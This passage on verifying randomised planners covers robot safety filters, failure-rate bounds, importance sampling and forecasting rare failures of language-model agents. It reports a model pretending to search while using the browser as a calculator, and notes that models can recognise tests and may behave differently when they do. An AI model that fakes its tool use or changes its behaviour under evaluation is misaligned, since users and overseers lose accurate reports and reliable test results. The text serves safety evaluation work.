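2. Compute everywhere that people and moving objects could be during that time, given their maximum speeds and the errors in the sensors.
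3. If the whole trajectory is safe, carry out the short piece and store the stopping manoeuvre.
4. If it isn't, carry out the stopping manoeuvre from the last trajectory that passed.

The robot always has a verified stop available, so it stays safe however bad the planner's proposals are, as long as the assumptions about speeds and errors are correct.

The stopping manoeuvre may swerve away from the danger or brake along the planned path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, argue that robots with learned policies need to brake along the path, because a swerve can take them to positions that no demonstration covered, where the policy may behave erratically. Their filter, PACS, changes only how fast the robot moves along its path. It turns each batch of actions from the policy into one smooth trajectory, which it can check 1,000 times a second.

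They simulated three tasks 100 times each, with a ball moving around the table. The results table shows average success rates. In the strict version, the arm must be still whenever contact is possible. The other version allows contact with too little energy to cause pain or injury.

| Filter | Strict version | Gentle contact allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 4% | not tested |
| Braking on the path, one action at a time | 41% | 44% |
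| PACS | 69% | 72% |

An ordinary controller with no safety check succeeded in 91% of runs, while the researchers' system with its check switched off succeeded in 70%. The system's lower success rate therefore seems to come mainly from how it follows the policy's actions, not from the braking.

A filter that changes only the timing does not change the policy's random choice of path. If a policy reaches round the left side of a cup in half of its attempts, the arm will still do so, unless it stops first. The timing may become more predictable, because anyone who steps into the path can make the robot wait at a place of their choosing. The simulation results include success rates but no measure of diversity.

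### Drawing the plan and its backup together

Filters that keep a backup still depend on the planner to propose something that has one. If a learned policy often chooses a manoeuvre from which the robot can't stop in time, the filter will intervene again and again. Jung and colleagues therefore draw the plan x and its backup k together, from the distribution

p(x, k) ∝ p(x) p(k) V(x, k),

where p(x) comes from the learned policy, p(k) describes the possible backups, and V is zero if the pair breaks a constraint and otherwise larger for better pairs.

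The plan and its backup both start as noise. At each step, the method produces several finished plans that the current noise could lead to, along with several candidate backups, and computes V for every pair. It then moves the plan and the backup towards the pairs that score well. It needs no gradient of V, so the constraint can be a simple yes-or-no check. If the final pair is still unsafe, which can happen, a conventional filter has to take over.

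The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze whose walls were thicker than in training. They compared it with RAIL, which draws a plan first and then looks for a backup. Each figure comes from 50 runs.

| Backup manoeuvres available | Safe successes, RAIL | Safe successes, joint | Steps with intervention, RAIL | Steps with intervention, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate briefly, then brake | 90% | 94% | 52% | 24% |
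| Only up and to the right | 62% | 76% | 61% | 40% |
| Only down and to the left | 60% | 88% | 72% | 47% |

With good backups, the success rates were similar, but the joint method needed the filter less than half as often. Its success rate advantage was larger when the backups were poor, because it could favour plans that suited the few backups available. It needs more computation, since it generates many finished plans at every step.

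Jung and colleagues say their method preserves diversity, but they show this only in pictures of sampled plans and give no score. In one picture, an arm's policy starts with several paths to a mug, and the method discards the unsafe ones. If only one path has a workable backup, the arm will take it every time, however varied the original policy was. The method also becomes less effective when the policy offers fewer distinct manoeuvres, since there may be no plan with a suitable backup.

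## Testing a randomised planner for safety and unpredictability

Evidence about a randomised planner has to come from many runs, or from a calculation that covers all of them. A courier robot that chooses uniformly among its three routes crashes on 0.67% of trips, so a single test trip ends safely 99.3% of the time. Two times in three, the test trip doesn't use the route along the drop. A single trip also gives almost no information about how easily an opponent could predict the next one.

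### How many safe runs are enough

If a randomised planner completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A planner that fails with probability p per run has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing all n runs without a failure. This is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and falls to about 5% when pn = 3. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure.

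The 3 comes from −ln 0.05. For 99% confidence, it becomes −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this more flexible version for early medical trials, where small groups often show no side effects. If one run out of n fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the designer would need 4.7 million runs instead of three million for the same bound.

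Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, apply this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars and conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Showing that a car causes fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to drive that far.

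The bound also requires that the test runs resemble real use and that the planner stay the same throughout. The designer has to choose n in advance, because anyone who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get a clean streak by luck. The tests must also detect any failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug studies that report no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a test detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

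Rare choices need separate tests. If the robot takes route C on 5% of trips, 1,000 trips include only about 50 on C. Even if all 50 are safe, the crash rate on C could be as high as 6%. But the designer controls the random draw and can make the robot take C 1,000 times in a row. If none of those trips ends in a crash, the upper bound on C's crash rate falls to 0.3%. Since the robot normally takes C on only 5% of trips, C then adds at most 0.015 percentage points to the overall crash rate.

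### Computing the failure probability

If the model has finitely many states, the designer can compute the failure probability instead of estimating it. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) explains that fixing the policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, which has no choices left in it. The chain moves from state s to state s′ with probability

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s, a, s′).

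Let f(s) be the probability of ever reaching a bad state from state s. It is 1 in the bad states and 0 in states that can't lead to one. In every other state, f(s) = Σ P(s, s′) f(s′), where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step. Programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, solve these equations.

For example, suppose the courier takes route C on a quarter of its trips and therefore crashes on 0.5% of them. After each safe trip, its shift ends with probability 10%. The chance f of a crash during the shift satisfies

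f = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.9 × f,

which gives f ≈ 4.8%. Estimating this to within half a percentage point by simulation would take about 7,000 shifts.

The answer is exact only for the model. If the crash rate on route C is really 3% instead of 2%, the true figure is 7.0%. The model must also include everything that affects the robot's choices. If the planner remembers earlier trips, or a safety filter changes its actions, the designer must add that memory or filter to the chain, which can make it much larger. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) notes that Storm can save work by exploring only the most relevant parts of the chain.

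Testers can check a hard constraint without knowing the probabilities the planner assigns to its actions. The result therefore stays valid if someone later changes those probabilities, as long as no previously impossible action becomes possible.

### Making rare failures common in simulation

Many planners are too complex for exact calculation, but engineers can still simulate them. Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for the change. If p(τ) is the true probability of trajectory τ and q(τ) is its probability in the altered simulation, each failure counts as p(τ)/q(τ) failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the estimate from k simulated runs as

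(1/k) Σ (p(τᵢ)/q(τᵢ)) h(τᵢ),

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the courier takes route A on 50% of trips, B on 49% and C on 1%, and crashes only on C, on 2% of its trips there. The overall crash rate is then 0.02%, and 1,000 ordinary simulated trips would most likely contain no crash. If the designer raises C's share to 50% in the simulation, 1,000 trips contain about ten crashes. Each counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a crash, so the estimate is 10 × 0.02/1,000, which is the correct 0.02%.

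The method assumes that the altered simulation produces every kind of failure often enough. Suppose that route B also has a crash rate of 0.1%, which nobody knows, and that the designer made room for C by cutting B to 1% of simulated trips. The true crash rate is now 0.069%. But 1,000 simulated trips include only about ten on B, so 99 times out of 100 there is no crash on B and the estimate stays near 0.02%. The other time, one crash on B counts as 49 crashes and pushes the estimate to about 5%. The estimates average out to the true rate, but almost every individual estimate is far from it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

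*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes tests of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut into the truck's lane while sensor noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two search methods found rare failures that ordinary random simulation did not. Engineers can use such failures to improve the truck even without knowing how common they are. Estimating a failure rate from them requires weighting them correctly and using a simulator whose noise resembles that of the real sensors.

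### Counting routes and repeats

The number of recorded trips limits how much unpredictability a tester can measure by counting how often each route occurs and putting the frequencies into Shannon's entropy formula. With 1,000 trips, the estimate can't exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, because the record can't contain more than 1,000 different routes. A planner that chooses uniformly among 10,000 routes has an entropy of 13.3 bits, but the estimate is about 9.9. The estimate is almost the same for a planner with a million routes, and for a robot that works through a fixed list of 1,000.

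Counting repeated routes is more informative. A thousand trips form 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs. If there are 10,000 equally likely routes, each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching, so about 50 pairs should match. The standard deviation is about 7, so a count between 36 and 64 is unremarkable.

In general, the expected number of matching pairs among n independent trips is

(n(n − 1)/2) × Σ pᵢ²,

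where pᵢ is the probability of route i. If the designer finds 200 matching pairs, Σ pᵢ² is about 0.0004, the same as for only 2,500 equally likely routes. If one route secretly gets 5% of the trips, the number rises to about 1,300. The test also limits what an ambusher with one guess can achieve, because the largest probability can't exceed the square root of Σ pᵢ². With 50 matches, that is about 1%.

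Too few matches are also a bad sign. A robot that works through a fixed list of routes produces no matches, which would almost never happen if it drew each route independently.

Two trips down the same street will differ by a few centimetres, so comparing exact paths would find no matches. The designer should first group trips by what the opponent needs to predict. The record should also show where the robot actually went, since a safety filter can turn many different random draws into the same outcome.

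### Training a predictor

Counting repeats misses some patterns in the order of the trips, such as the dispatcher's rule against taking the same route twice in a row. To find them, the designer can train a program to predict the next route from everything the opponent might know, such as earlier trips, the time of day and the gate the robot used. The designer trains the program on the first part of the record and tests it on the rest.

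If the three routes are equally likely and chosen independently on each trip, no predictor will be right more than a third of the time on average. Over 1,000 test trips, the standard deviation of its success rate is 1.5 percentage points, so a rate of 35% could be luck, but 40% almost certainly means there is a pattern. With the dispatcher's rule, a good predictor would reach 50%.

If the predictor gives a probability for each route, the designer can also average −log₂ of the probability it gave to the route the robot took. Apart from sampling error, this average is never lower than the true entropy of the route given the information the predictor had. For the dispatcher's robot, the average would be 1 bit, so the robot is less random than the 1.58 bits calculated from its route frequencies would imply.

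Even if the test predictor fails to anticipate the planner's choices, an opponent with more data or a better method might succeed. A random number generator with a guessable seed would pass both the repeat test and the prediction test, so testers have to inspect the generator separately.

### Agents that sample their plans

A language-model agent is also a randomised planner. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and software draws one at random. The resulting text includes the agent's plans and its commands to other programs. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are.

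In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on 500 programming tasks. Scores for the same configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt on average. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time.

Scores on a single task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found that, in 42% of the configurations they tested, repeating a run changed whether the agent finished at all. They recommend about five runs to compare configurations reliably. That is far too few for a safety claim, because five runs without a failure show only, with 95% confidence,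 that the failure rate is below about 45%.

Angell and colleagues tested how often safety-trained models respond harmfully to 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Harmless changes to a request's wording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so results for one wording may not hold for others.

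Small failure rates matter when an agent has many users. An agent that fails once in a million runs, and runs a million times a day, fails once a day on average. Three million test runs without a failure would not rule this out, because they only show that the rate is below about one in a million.

### Estimating an agent's rare failures

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs if the tester has a version of the model that fails more often. Angell and colleagues make one by shifting the model's internal activations towards harmful answers. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Yang and colleagues instead retrain a copy of the model to produce the failure. They tested this on more than 300 rare events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events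 with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the training. These tests used small models because checking such estimates takes many samples.

Another approach is to measure the failure rate in less safe versions of the model, where failures are more common, and extrapolate to the real model. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended a model with a variant that lacked its safety training. As the blend moved towards the safe model, the logarithm of the failure rate fell in roughly a straight line. By extending this line, they identified which requests the safe model would occasionally answer, using up to 30 times fewer runs than direct testing.

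*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gets the slope of such a line from a single batch of up to about 1,000 labelled runs, plus a scan that needs little compute and no labels. Of 41 estimates compared with direct measurements, 37 were within a factor of three. The method worked for failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

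Extrapolation can miss a failure that the unsafe variant doesn't share. A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's article gives an example. Suppose a model calls users "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000, but the unsafe variant hardly ever says "buffoon". Extrapolation would then predict one insult per million replies, when the true rate is about eleven. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and devote more of the budget to unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. This still depends on recognising which unfinished answers are risky.

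### Forecasting from small tests to deployment

These methods estimate the failure rate for a given prompt or a fixed set of prompts, but a deployed agent receives many that no tester has seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how risky the worst of these will be. They first measure the probability p that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, which is usually above zero even if the behaviour never appears in the test. They then convert it to a score,

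ψ = −log(−log p),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare each score is. Extending the line gives the score to expect from a one-in-a-million prompt.

On this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁶. Then −log p (base 10) shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast for the riskiest prompt is p = 10⁻⁴·⁵ in 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻³·⁴, or 1 in 2,400, in 100,000.

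To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes for this task. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all scores were too low 72% of the time.

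The forecast assumes that the line stays straight and that the test prompts are of the same kinds as the deployment prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show how the second assumption can fail. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million will probably contain none, while a deployment with ten billion will contain about a hundred. They also used the method on real prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

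The proposed remedy is to train the model until its forecasts are accurate. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks, without making the worst cases riskier. It cannot help with kinds of prompt that are also missing from the training.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues get representative prompts by taking recent ChatGPT conversations and removing the last reply, which the new model then rewrites. Automated graders count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compare the rates with those measured after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models.

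The method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall for 12 of the 13 types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half. Predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right for 7. But for GPT-5.4, the method's forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The largest error was for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between the test system and the real one.

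Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, which matters because recognising a test could change its behaviour. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled about 99% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because a command may delete a file or send a message. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, then asked another model to pick the real run from a pair. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the imitating model had access to the original run, the code and past responses, and 11.6% of the time without them.

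The method still can't find very rare failures. With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers expected to notice a new type of misbehaviour reliably only if it occurred at least once in about 35,000 replies. For a known failure that the graders always catch, the 3/n rule would give a bound of 1 in 233,000. The figures differ because people need to see more examples of an unknown type before they recognise it.

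### Logs and retesting

Engineers need to repeat a failed run to find the cause, so they should log the random seed, the planner's version, its inputs and any change that a filter made. For a language-model agent, the seed may not be enough to reproduce the run. Bjarnason and colleagues found that rounding and the way servers process requests together made results vary even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. The log should therefore also include the tokens that the agent produced and the responses from its tools.

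The logs must stay secret because they contain the seeds. If each run uses a fresh, independent seed, a leaked seed compromises only that run.

A test result applies only to the version tested. Williams and colleagues measured hateful content in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. A bound for one of these models would have been a poor estimate for the next. Unpredictability also needs retesting when constraints are added, because they may close some of the planner's routes.

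### Acceptance checklist

1. Write down the highest acceptable failure rate, the number of runs expected in use, and what each opponent must not be able to predict.
2. For hard constraints, prove that no possible sequence of moves breaks them, and list the assumptions behind the proof.
3. For soft constraints, compute the failure probability with a model checker or run enough representative tests for the 3/n rule. Test each rare manoeuvre separately.
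4. If the estimate relies on altered simulations or extrapolation, compare it with direct tests at a failure rate high enough to measure.
5. Count repeats in the executed trips, grouped by what the opponent needs to predict.
6. Train a new predictor against the finished system, and inspect the random number generator.
7. Replay a logged failure, and check who can read the logs.
8. Repeat the affected tests after any change to the model, the constraints, the filter or the conditions of use.
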